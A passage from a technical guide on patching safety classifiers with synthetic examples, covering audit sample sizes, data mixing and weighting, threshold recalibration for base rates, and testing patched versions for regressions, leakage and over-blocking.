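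Often the developer only needs to know that the error rate is below some limit. If the rate were e, the chance of finding no errors in n texts would be (1 − e)^n. The middle column below lists values of n that keep this chance at or below 5%. The last column allows for one error.

| Error rate to rule out | Texts to read if none is wrong | Texts to read if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
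| 2% or more | 149 | 236 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The developer should choose a row of the table before starting to read. If they instead read more texts each time they find an error, until the numbers look acceptable, the result will be less reliable than the table shows.

One random sample from the whole patch can miss a problem in a small part of it. Suppose 90% of the new texts are neutral statements about immigrants and 10% are news reports that quote an insult. A sample of 100 would include only about ten news reports. Even if all ten had correct labels, the error rate for news reports could be as high as 26%. The developer should therefore draw a separate sample for each kind of text and each label.

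OpenAI uses a similar approach to audit its annotators. For each category of harm, auditors read 10 texts that annotators labelled as forbidden and 10 that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be forbidden. The first group shows where annotators were too strict, and the second can reveal forbidden texts that they missed. The auditors then calculate the annotators' F1 score, treating the audit labels as correct. Markov and colleagues prefer this to simple agreement, which can be very high because most texts are safe. Twenty texts are too few to measure a low error rate, but they can expose a serious problem, and OpenAI repeats the audits regularly.

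An audit can also show how much to trust a judge model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small sample with both human and judge labels to evaluate systems when the judge is imperfect, including a classifier for hateful comments. The same idea works for a patch. Suppose a judge flags 480 of 4,000 labels as wrong, which is 12%. In the audit, it flagged 80% of the labels that people found wrong and 5% of those they found correct. If e is the true error rate, then

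0.80e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.12, and therefore e ≈ 9.3%.

About 373 labels are wrong, and the judge has flagged 299 of them along with 181 correct ones. Deleting every flagged text would leave 3,520 texts, of which about 75, or 2.1%, have wrong labels. This estimate depends on the judge flagging 80% of wrong labels, a figure that is uncertain if the audit contained few of them. A random sample of 200 texts would contain about 19 wrong labels.

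The auditors must read texts that the judge accepted as well as those it flagged, because any mistakes the judge shares with the generator will be in the accepted texts. If those mistakes have something in common, such as a coded insult that both models missed, the developer can search the rest of the patch for it.

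## Mixing the new examples with real data and resetting the threshold

After a patch passes its checks, the developer mixes it with the rest of the training data. This means deciding what share of the data the patch should make up, whether some examples should count more than others, and whether to train a new classifier or continue training the old one. Each decision can shift the classifier's scores, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable.

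### What synthetic and real examples added at OpenAI

Markov and colleagues compared three training sets, each including the one before. The first held about 90,000 public texts from academic datasets and the web. The second added the 69,000 curated synthetic examples, the best documented of which are template sentences about groups and objects. The third added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC on other texts from that traffic, averaged over three training runs.

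| Category | Public texts | Synthetic added | Real added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

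Although there were fewer real texts than synthetic ones, the real texts raised the score more in seven of the eight categories. The exception was sexual content involving minors, where the synthetic texts raised the score by 0.187 and the real ones by 0.132.

Real examples had an advantage in this test because they came from the same source as the test texts. OpenAI's traffic was usually much longer than the public texts, and much of it was prompts that contained worked examples. A classifier learns nothing about such prompts from a sentence like "Latinos are selfish". If most of the synthetic examples were like this, the small gain for self-harm is also unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how well synthetic texts on self-harm would work.

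Because of the order in which OpenAI added the data, there is no result for a classifier trained on the public and real texts without the synthetic ones. Such a classifier might have reached 0.84 for hate, which would mean the synthetic examples no longer helped by the end. It might equally have reached only 0.75, which would mean they were still adding about 0.09. The table does show that synthetic examples can help when real ones are missing, but that they were a poor substitute for real ones in most categories.

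The fall for graphic violence may be partly noise. The table appears to use the same validation set as OpenAI's experiment on choosing texts to label, which had about 5,500 texts from its traffic. If OpenAI drew them at random, only about 14 would contain graphic violence, since random sampling found it in 0.25% of texts.

The fall also disappeared under domain-adversarial training, a method for making a classifier work on texts from a different source. An extra component, the critic, takes the classifier's internal representations as input and learns to score public texts as differently as possible from real traffic. The classifier learns to predict the labels while keeping that difference small, so it relies less on features that only reveal a text's source. The real texts don't need labels, and OpenAI used 100,000 of them. With public texts alone, the method raised the AUPRC for self-harm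 from 0.063 to 0.281. With the synthetic examples included, it raised graphic violence from 0.093 to 0.507. Once the training data included labelled real texts, the method added only 0.011 for self-harm and lowered hate from 0.843 to 0.818. It is therefore most useful to a developer who has traffic but hasn't yet labelled it.

### Choosing which real texts to label

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose the real texts that are most worth labelling. OpenAI scored a large random sample of its traffic, with personal information masked, and then selected texts in three ways at once:

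- at random, so that part of the new data still resembled ordinary traffic;
- from texts that scored above a threshold, which were likely to be forbidden;
- from texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

In a final step, each kind of text was sampled in proportion to the square root of its count, which kept common kinds from crowding out the others. If one kind has 10,000 texts and another has 100, the first supplies ten times as many examples rather than a hundred times.

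To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. The table gives the shares they found as the number of forbidden texts per batch of 2,000.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30 | 511 | 17 |
| Hate | 3 | 62 | 18 |
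| Self-harm | 2 | 37 | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 1 | 13 | 22 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 5 | 48 | 10 |

About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning also improved AUPRC more than random sampling did in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare categories.

Active learning is better at finding harmless texts that score high than harmful texts that score low. A harmless text that scores 0.95 has a fair chance of being selected because the second method picks high-scoring texts. A veiled threat that scores 0.05 has neither a high score nor an uncertain one, so only the random part of the sample can include it. Synthetic examples are most valuable for these confident misses, if someone has noticed the pattern.

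### How large a share the patch should take

The best share of synthetic examples differs so much between experiments that no single figure is a safe default. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, tested several shares on chat messages from the game World of Tanks, using six categories from harmless to extremist. About 81% of the 42,959 training messages were harmless, and only 24 were extremist. A language model paraphrased messages from the rarer categories, and Pulipaka mixed the paraphrases into the training data for Llama 3.1 8B.

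The classifier's F1, averaged over the six categories, was 0.597 without synthetic data and 0.623 with 5% synthetic data. For every other share that Pulipaka tried between 2% and 15%, F1 was lower than without synthetic data, ranging from 0.465 to 0.585.

The evidence for a narrow optimum at 5% is weak. A share of 10% did better than 7%, which is hard to explain if the classifier simply gets worse beyond the optimum. The test set contained only three extremist messages and eight threats, and each category counts for a sixth of the average. If the best classifier had missed one more extremist message, its average would have dropped by 0.032, more than the gain from the synthetic data. On the validation set, which developers normally use to make such choices, the classifier without synthetic data scored higher, 0.655 against 0.627.

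A second experiment shows more clearly how a developer could choose the wrong synthetic share by testing on a mix of real and synthetic examples. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) used a language model to change facts in real news articles to make fake ones. When the test set also contained synthetic articles, one simple classifier's F1 rose steadily with the synthetic share of the training data, from 0.529 to 0.695. On real articles alone, larger synthetic shares made the classifiers worse. BERT's F1 rose slightly from 0.778 with no synthetic data to 0.789 with 10%, then fell to 0.734 with 20% and 0.432 with 30%.

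Part of that decline may come from a lack of real data. Sittar and colleagues had only 338 synthetic articles, so unless they repeated some, a 30% synthetic share limited them to at most 789 of the about 2,500 real articles available. Adding synthetic examples to a dataset is a different experiment from replacing real ones. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way (2024)* tested replacement in fact verification and question answering, keeping the size of the training set fixed. Replacing up to 90% of the human-written examples reduced performance only slightly on most datasets, while replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. In sets of 5,000, including just 125 human-written examples reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

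The best share of synthetic text also depends on the kind of text and the size of the model. In experiments on training language models from scratch, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training (2025)* found that about 30% worked best for one kind of rephrased web text. For text rephrased as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. The exact percentages may not carry over to classifiers.

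Finished classifiers vary just as widely. Sangfor's patches are small: Ming and colleagues kept 2,000 to 2,800 texts from each, compared with about 200,000 in the original training data. *HaloGuard 1.0*, by contrast, describes a classifier trained almost entirely on generated texts, so the important proportions are those between kinds of text:

| Kind of text | All 46 languages | Target for English alone |
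|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35% | 30% |
| Harmless, close to a forbidden subject | 48% | 40% |
| Harmless, general | 17% | 30% |

The share of general texts is lower in the full set, probably because the developers translated harmful texts and their harmless twins. They also limited how often the program could repeat examples from small groups.

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, describes a different mixture for a model that sorts documents into seven categories, such as passwords, medical records, malicious code and safe files. Of its 78,358 training examples, 51% are ordinary synthetic texts and 8% are what he calls hard negatives, which include dangerous documents that look safe and safe ones that look dangerous. GPT-4 wrote both groups, so 59% of the data is generated.

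The original collection was badly skewed towards descriptions of software vulnerabilities, which made up 50,000 of its 116,956 examples. Dobrovolskyi capped each of 51 subcategories at 5,000 examples and generated more texts for those with few examples. The cap cut the vulnerability descriptions to 8,475.

On 500 documents from public datasets, training raised the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 93.8%. But on medical transcriptions, a source he had left out of the training data, training on the broad mixture lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%. In most or all of the errors, the model confused two sensitive categories, medical and personal information, which would matter less than letting a sensitive record through. Neither Dobrovolskyi nor HaloGuard's developers report results for other proportions, so their mixtures are starting points, and other proportions might work better.

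### Repeating and weighting examples

A small patch can get lost in a large training set. The developer can give it more influence without writing more texts, either by repeating them or by multiplying their errors by a weight during training. If a patch has m texts and the rest of the data has N, giving each patch text the weight w gives the patch an effective share of

q = wm / (wm + N), and therefore w = qN / ((1 − q)m).

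If the 149 safe texts about immigrants are mixed with 10,000 others, giving them an effective share of 5% requires weighting each one by w = 0.05 × 10,000 / (0.95 × 149) ≈ 3.5. A weight of 50 would raise their share to 43%, and the classifier would train on the same 149 texts over and over.

Another way to set the share is to draw real and synthetic examples separately for each batch, the small group of examples the model learns from at one step. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data (2025)* does this for detecting objects in images. Its dataset has ten synthetic pictures for every real one, but a typical batch has equal numbers of each. Training therefore uses each real picture ten times as often as each synthetic one. The large synthetic collection adds variety without reducing the influence of the real data.

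Repetition in real data can be useful too. Exact duplicates made up 40% of Pulipaka's training messages, and removing them cut F1 from 0.60 to 0.44. Pulipaka suggests that the duplicates acted as extra weighting. They may also have shown the classifier which messages players send most often. Neither reason applies to duplicates produced by a generator, so removing them from a patch still makes sense.

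Keeping only the texts that the classifier gets wrong is risky. Ming and colleagues had the current classifier judge each generated text eight times. They called a text hard if the classifier was wrong at least once or its average confidence was 0.8 or lower. They kept all the hard texts and some easy ones. The number of easy texts was 25% of the number of hard ones for the label that the classifier handled worse, and 50% for the other label. The table compares the F1 scores, in per cent, for this choice and three alternatives.

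| Texts kept | Gambling: texts | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: texts | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard texts only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard texts, easy ones at the chosen rates | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |
| Hard texts, easy ones at the opposite rates | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |

Training on the hard texts alone lowered performance by about nine points. For gambling, it also produced a false-positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 1.5% at the chosen rates. The original classifier had missed most requests for help with gambling, so most of the hard texts were harmful, and training only on them made the classifier flag too many harmless texts. Keeping all 4,000 texts worked about as well as selecting among them. Selection mainly saves computation, which matters to Sangfor because every later round reuses the same texts.

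### Retraining or continuing

Continuing to train the existing classifier on the new examples alone is quick, but the classifier may forget what it learned earlier. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training (2025)* found that image classifiers trained on only the newest attack usually forgot the previous one quickly. Mixing earlier attacks back in, a practice known as replay, gave results generally comparable to training from scratch and took much less computation.

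*AdaptiveGuard* uses a different safeguard. It trains its classifier on new attacks with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. The classifier then had a median F1 of 0.85 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.80 for a version trained by updating all the parameters. Both versions caught nearly all the new attacks.

The ordinary test set had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, so a program that flagged all of them would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80, with "unsafe" as the label to detect. The fully updated classifier scored between 0.800 and 0.801 after each of the ten attacks, so it had probably learned to flag everything. Each update used about 50 attacks and no harmless texts, and flagging everything is the easiest way to fit such data. LoRA limited the damage, but including harmless examples would address the cause.

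Sangfor instead retrains from the base language model every time, using all the data it has kept. Ming and colleagues say this stops the classifier from forgetting earlier threats, since they stay in the training data, and lets the company discard a bad patch without leaving any trace in the next version. The classifier's F1 on Classical Chinese disguises, the first threat patched, was still 96% after five more rounds.

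They also tried AdaptiveGuard's LoRA updates on the same generated texts. For the four threats that its detector flagged, F1 was 86% to 94%, compared with 96% to 98% for Sangfor's final classifier. The two systems started from different models, so the update method may not explain the whole gap.

Retraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch took about six hours on eight H100 processors. When retraining is that quick, it is the safer choice. For a much larger model, a developer could continue training on the new examples mixed with a sample of the old data, and retrain from scratch less often.

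### What a score means when the base rate differs

Training data usually contain far more forbidden texts than real traffic does, so a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance that a real text is forbidden. Let t be the forbidden share of the training data, b the base rate in traffic and s the score. Let L be the number of times more common a text like this one is among forbidden texts than among acceptable ones. By Bayes' rule, if the score is an accurate probability for the training data,

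s / (1 − s) = L × t / (1 − t).

In traffic, the same text has a probability c of being forbidden, where

c / (1 − c) = L × b / (1 − b).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

c / (1 − c) = s / (1 − s) × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)].

HaloGuard's data is 35% harmful. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to corrected odds of 1 × (0.01/0.99) / (0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.0188, which is a probability of 0.0188/1.0188, or about 1.8%. The table gives more values, including some for the rate of self-harm in OpenAI's prompts.

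| Score | Probability at a base rate of 1% | Probability at a base rate of 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 43% |

The correction assumes that scores are accurate probabilities on data like the training data, that annotators apply the same policy to training data and traffic, and that the two differ only in their proportions of acceptable and forbidden texts. The third assumption requires acceptable training texts to resemble acceptable traffic, and forbidden training texts to resemble forbidden traffic.

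A patch breaks that assumption by design. After the developer adds 149 safe texts about "all immigrants", the phrase is much more common in acceptable training texts than in acceptable traffic. Texts with the phrase then get lower scores than they would if the assumption held, so their corrected probability is too low. Active learning also breaks the assumption, because it selects texts by their scores. Weighting or repeating examples changes t, so the developer has to calculate t from the weighted data.

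The formula still helps explain why a patch can make an old threshold wrong. Suppose the newspaper trains on 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them abusive, and then adds 1,000 threats. The odds of abuse in the training data double from 1,000/9,000 to 2,000/9,000. If nothing else changes, the odds for every comment double too, and a comment that used to score 0.54 now scores 0.70. Keeping the threshold at 0.7 would have the same effect as lowering it to 0.54 before the patch, even for comments unrelated to threats.

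### Setting the threshold on real traffic

The correction changes every score but not their order, so applying it is equivalent to moving the threshold. A developer with access to traffic can skip the formula and choose the threshold directly, using a recent random sample of that traffic, which should exclude texts the classifier has trained on. Texts from the random part of OpenAI's selection would qualify if the developer kept them out of training, but those chosen for their scores would not.

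Suppose the newspaper can accept a false-positive rate of 2%. The patched classifier scores 10,000 recent comments, of which about 9,900 are presumably acceptable, so the newspaper can tolerate 198 false alarms. Moderators read down from the highest score and stop at the 198th acceptable comment, whose score becomes the threshold. If they have also found 80 forbidden comments by then, they have read 278. They don't need to read the other 9,722, which score below the threshold and so can't be false alarms. A sample of 1,000 would require less reading but be much less exact, because it would include only 20 false alarms and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

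Recall takes more work to estimate because it depends on how many forbidden comments score below the threshold. If moderators read 1,000 of the 9,722 at random and find two forbidden ones, the best estimate is 19 misses and a recall of 81%. But the true number of misses could plausibly be between 2 and 70, which puts recall anywhere from 53% to 97%. Moderators can estimate recall more efficiently by reading every comment that scores just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, and only a sample of the rest. In the newspaper's original table, 807 comments score between 0.3 and 0.7, and reading them all would find 15 of the 20 misses.

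A developer who cannot label any traffic can still keep the workload constant by setting the threshold so that the new classifier flags the same share of traffic as the old one. Peng and colleagues similarly held the refusal rate steady in their jailbreak experiments. Matching the old share prevents a sudden rise in flagged texts, but it does not show whether the new flags are more accurate.

Each category needs its own threshold. HaloGuard's developers leave the choice to the operator, since a consumer chatbot may need a different threshold from a research tool.

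## Testing whether the patch worked

A retrained classifier will usually get the examples in its patch right, because it trained on them. To find out how it does on other texts, the developer can run the old and new versions on five kinds of text:

1. *Fresh examples of the weakness*, to see whether the fix extends beyond the patch.
2. *Old test sets*, including those for earlier weaknesses, to catch regressions, which are errors that the old version did not make.
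3. *Harmless near-neighbours*, which are acceptable texts that resemble forbidden ones, to catch over-blocking.
4. *Real traffic*, to see how many flags the patch adds or removes in use.
5. *New attacks* from another round of red-teaming, to find what the patch missed.

### Fresh examples of the weakness

Fresh test examples should come from a different writer or generator than the patch's training examples. Otherwise the classifier may do well on them because it has learned the author's habits, as happened with the annotators in Vidgen and colleagues' study.

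Suppose the newspaper has patched its classifier against threats phrased as concern, and the new version catches all 100 threats that a different moderator wrote for the test. As with an audit sample, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a classifier that misses 3% of such threats would catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After a test with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts, so ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 texts.

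The rule assumes that the texts are independent. A hundred threats generated from five templates may provide little more information than five threats would. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that process both images and text, handles related test cases by resampling them in groups. It builds 10,000 artificial test sets by drawing whole groups at random from the real set, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of their scores to estimate how uncertain the original score is.

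If some threats still get through, the developer has to decide whether the new version is really better than the old one. Both have judged the same texts, so only the texts on which they differ matter. Let b be the number that only the new version gets right and c the number that only the old version gets right. McNemar's test, which Young (2025) uses in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* to compare ten safety classifiers, calculates

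(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. Suppose the old version misses 60 of 200 threats and the new one misses 46. If the new version fixed 18 errors and made 4 new ones, the result is 14²/22 ≈ 8.9, which is good evidence of an improvement. If it fixed 50 and made 36 new ones, the result is 14²/86 ≈ 2.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Those 36 new errors would also be worth examining.

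### Keeping relatives of the training texts out of the test

Leakage occurs when information about the test set gets into the training process. Copying a test text into the training data causes leakage, but so can including related texts. For example, if the harmful text from the earlier lock-picking twins is in the training data and its harmless twin is in the test set, the test no longer measures how the classifier handles an unfamiliar subject. If the training data also contain a translation of the harmless twin, the classifier has already been trained on the test text's content and label.

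*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a rule that prevents this. A text, its twin, all disguised or reformatted versions of either, and all their translations form one group, and a program assigns the whole group to training, evaluation or testing. Searching for duplicates afterwards would not be enough, because twins and translations are different strings.

The rule matters more as the groups get larger. If a program instead assigned each text separately, with 80% going to the training data, a test text's twin would be in training 80% of the time. In a group of ten, at least one of a test text's nine relatives would almost certainly be in training (probability 1 − 0.2^9).

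Grouping examples by subject does not remove similarities that come from a shared source. Mo and colleagues combined nine safety datasets but kept two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, out of training. They split the other seven at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives the F1 scores, in per cent, of four fine-tuned classifiers at detecting unsafe texts.

| Classifier | Same sources as training | Sources kept out |
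|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |

The four classifiers look equally good on the random split, but their F1 scores on the new sources span almost 30 points. F1 depends on the share of unsafe texts, so a change in that share may explain some of the overall drop, but it cannot explain the gaps between classifiers tested on the same texts.

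A classifier can score low on new texts for reasons other than leakage. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector of malicious instructions had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But the unseen prompts are plain harmful and harmless requests, so a detector built to recognise hidden instructions might miss the harmful ones without having memorised anything. All ten classifiers Young tested did worse on his new prompts than on public ones, but he had deliberately made the new prompts subtle.

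The developer can also leak information by making decisions based on test results. *GuardNet* ranks classifiers by their highest F1 at any threshold on the same 200 prompts. This overstates the performance of all of them, because nobody can choose the best threshold for future traffic in advance. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* avoids this by choosing the threshold on one half of the groups and calculating the score on the other half.

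HaloGuard's developers ran the multilingual benchmark PolyGuardPrompts at every major stage of training and used the results to adjust their data mixture. The benchmark therefore influenced the classifier, although they describe it as a test on unfamiliar data. Its English texts also come largely from WildGuardMix, and WildGuard is the largest source of the real prompts that HaloGuard's generator imitated. A developer can keep one test set from influencing training by leaving it unused until just before release.

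### Regressions and harmless near-neighbours

An average over old test sets can rise while one category gets worse. When Markov and colleagues added synthetic examples, the average AUPRC over the eight categories rose from 0.38 to 0.46, but the AUPRC for graphic violence fell. The developer should therefore check each category and each earlier weakness separately.

When a developer checks many scores, some will fall by chance. If a patch changes nothing and the developer runs 20 tests at the 5% level, on average one will still come out significant. To guard against this, Young requires much stronger evidence for each of his 45 comparisons. That is risky when checking for regressions, because it makes real damage easier to overlook. Retesting the suspicious category on fresh texts takes more work but avoids the problem.

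Results by language matter just as much. In HaloGuard's multilingual evaluation, the smaller of its two classifiers had an average false-positive rate of 23.9%, but the rate was 68.5% for Indic languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian languages.

The harmless test texts should closely resemble the texts in the patch. For the newspaper's veiled threats, they would include expressions of sincere concern, such as "Shame about the traffic on your road. Is the bypass still planned?" General tests of over-blocking are also useful. For example, XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

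*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports a false-positive rate of 4.00% on XSTest for a classifier that had not trained on it. That is only ten wrongly flagged prompts, so the true rate for prompts of this kind could be from about 2% to 7%. The same classifier wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. A false-positive rate is therefore only meaningful with a description of the harmless texts used to measure it.

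### What happens in real traffic

On WildJailbreak, that classifier also had a precision of 99.03% and a recall of 96.70%. Precision was this high despite the false alarms because the test has almost ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 10%.

Small changes in the false-positive rate matter a great deal in traffic, where most messages are harmless. At the 0.04% rate of self-harm content in OpenAI's prompts, a million messages would contain 400 such texts. A patch that raised recall from 70% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6% would catch 40 more of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 more messages.

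| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm texts flagged (of 400) | 280 | 320 | +40 |
| Other texts flagged (of 999,600) | 4,998 | 5,998 | +1,000 |
| Precision | 5.3% | 5.1% | −0.2 points |

The classifier raises 25 more false alarms for each additional self-harm text it catches. That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot mention a helpline, but probably not if it suspends the user's account.

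The result also depends on an uncertain base rate. In another random sample of OpenAI's traffic, annotators found self-harm in 0.09% of texts. At that rate, the patch would catch 90 more texts, with nearly the same number of false alarms as at the earlier rate, or about 11 for each additional text caught.

With a separate sample for each version, the developer would need about 86,000 labelled acceptable messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points. Running both versions on the same messages takes far less labelling, because people need to read only the messages on which the versions disagree. The old version can keep making the decisions while the new one scores the same traffic in the background.

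Suppose the two versions disagree on 186 of 100,000 messages:

- The new version flags 145 that the old one passed. Reviewers find that 5 are forbidden and 140 are acceptable.
- It passes 41 that the old one flagged, of which 1 is forbidden and 40 are acceptable.

The patch added a net 100 false alarms and 4 correct flags. By McNemar's test, the rise in false alarms is clearly real (100²/180 ≈ 56), while the gain in correct flags could be chance (4²/6 ≈ 2.7). The fresh examples are better evidence of improved recall because ordinary traffic contains so few forbidden texts. Comparing disagreements also misses forbidden texts that both versions pass.

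Counting the new flags by topic also helps, because Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points overall but blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations.

### Attacking the new version

Another round of red-teaming can find variants that nobody thought of while writing the patch or the tests. The developer can count successful attacks or, like Ziegler and colleagues, measure how long people need to find a failure. Attackers get better with practice, so testing the old version first may make the patch look weaker than it is. Giving each attacker the two versions in random order, without saying which is which, makes the comparison fairer.

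HaloGuard's developers describe a continuous competition in which outsiders attack the classifier and successful attacks become training data for the next version. They have not yet published results showing that attacks become harder over time. Attacks in a version's training data, and close variants of them, can't be used to test that version, so it makes sense to set some successful attacks aside for testing.

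### Planting a blind spot on purpose

A developer never knows exactly which texts a natural blind spot includes or how well the classifier would do without it. Lippmann and colleagues avoided this problem by creating blind spots themselves. They picked 600 positive and 600 negative words from published lists, then trained film-review classifiers on data from which they had removed reviews containing some of those words. For comparison, they trained one classifier on all the data and another on a small random selection.

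The researchers then wrote descriptions of the missing kinds of review, had ChatGPT generate matching sentences, and retrained the classifiers. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors on reviews that an attack program had altered.

| Training data | Reviews | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 25,000 | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| Random selection | 2,500 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
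| Without chosen positive words | 2,439 | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| Without chosen negative words | 3,138 | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Without half of each list | 2,438 | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

Errors fell by 74–81% in the classifiers with planted blind spots and by 31% in the one trained on equally little data but without a planted gap. This is good evidence that examples aimed at a known gap help more than examples added to a classifier that is only short of data. However, errors also fell by 55% in the classifier trained on all the reviews, so part of the benefit was unrelated to the planted gaps.

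The improvement is also narrower than it appears from the percentages, because most of it seems to come from lower confidence in wrong answers. Lower confidence probably also explained some of the gains when the researchers compared people with GPT-3.5. After retraining, the attack program could still change the verdict almost as often, with a difference of under two percentage points in every case. Accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by less than one point. A safety classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would still let through a threat whose score rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

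The researchers also knew what was missing and described it precisely, which a developer with a natural blind spot can't do. They used a small network with no pretraining, so it learned about language only from the reviews. A large language model may have already learned about the missing kind of text during pretraining, which would make a gap harder to create deliberately.

The newspaper could run a more realistic version. One developer removes all comments about boxing from the training data and trains a classifier on the rest. A colleague who doesn't know what is missing then has to find and patch the weakness by the usual process. A third classifier, trained with the original boxing comments, shows how good the result could have been. If the false-positive rate on harmless comments about boxing is 30% with the gap, 12% after the patch and 6% with the original comments, the patch has removed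 three quarters of the extra errors caused by the gap.

### When the benchmark is wrong

HaloGuard's smaller classifier averages an F1 of 90.9 across seven public benchmarks, while the best classifier from another developer in the comparison averages 87.0. It wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* claims that most of these apparent misses are errors in the benchmarks' labels. The table shows the scores before and after the developers corrected the labels they considered wrong.

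| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
| False-positive rate | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Share of harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The developers made the corrections after reviewing 1,420 failures themselves, and they blamed the benchmark for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. The paper doesn't say whether people or language models did the reviewing, or whether the reviewers knew the classifier's verdict.

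Reviewing only the failures also favours the classifier. Suppose a harmless prompt is mislabelled "harmful". If the classifier passes it, reviewers correct the apparent miss to a right answer. If the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct and nobody checks it. The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they did not review every failure, but they also reviewed none of the apparent successes.

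Some of the disputed labels reflect different policies. The developers count "Tell me a joke about men" and a Spanish request about stalking someone's Facebook photos as harmless, but another company might reasonably disagree. HaloGuard looks for harmful requests and gives a low score to an insult that contains no request, whereas OpenAI's dataset has labels for hate and harassment. The larger HaloGuard classifier is harder to assess because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, and another lists 3.5% and 9.6%.

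Other researchers have also found doubtful labels in safety benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a different safety classifier, reports a manual check of some of its errors on five benchmarks. A substantial share of those errors came from labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. For example, the benchmarks labelled prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft as safe, whereas HaloGuard's developers usually found the opposite mistake. Like HaloGuard's developers, GLiGuard's were judging their own classifier.

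The relabelling by Mo and colleagues is more independent because they were building a benchmark and did not start from one classifier's errors. Their nine datasets include four that HaloGuard's developers used. Three language models from different companies labelled all 32,460 texts, and people settled the 12,327 (38%) on which the models disagreed. This percentage is not an error rate for the original labels, because disagreement about the category of harm also counted. People did not check the texts on which all three models agreed, so mistakes that the models share may remain.

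Some of HaloGuard's apparent misses are probably labelling errors, but no one has independently confirmed the 77% figure. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed the errors of a later HaloGuard classifier, they attributed only 19.4% of them to the benchmark labels. In a fairer review, people outside the project would apply a written policy to a random sample of failures and successes, without seeing the labels or the classifier's verdicts.

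For comparing two versions of a classifier, random label errors are a smaller problem. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of

A(1 − ε) + (1 − A)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

If a fraction ε of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured difference between two versions of the classifier is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels wrong, a ten-point improvement looks like eight. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* applies the same argument to a gap between two of its measures, and warns that errors related to the classifier's scores could enlarge the gap instead. For example, if a benchmark labels every quoted insult as hateful, a patch that teaches the classifier to accept quotations in news reports will lower the classifier's score on that benchmark.

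## New weaknesses that a patch can create

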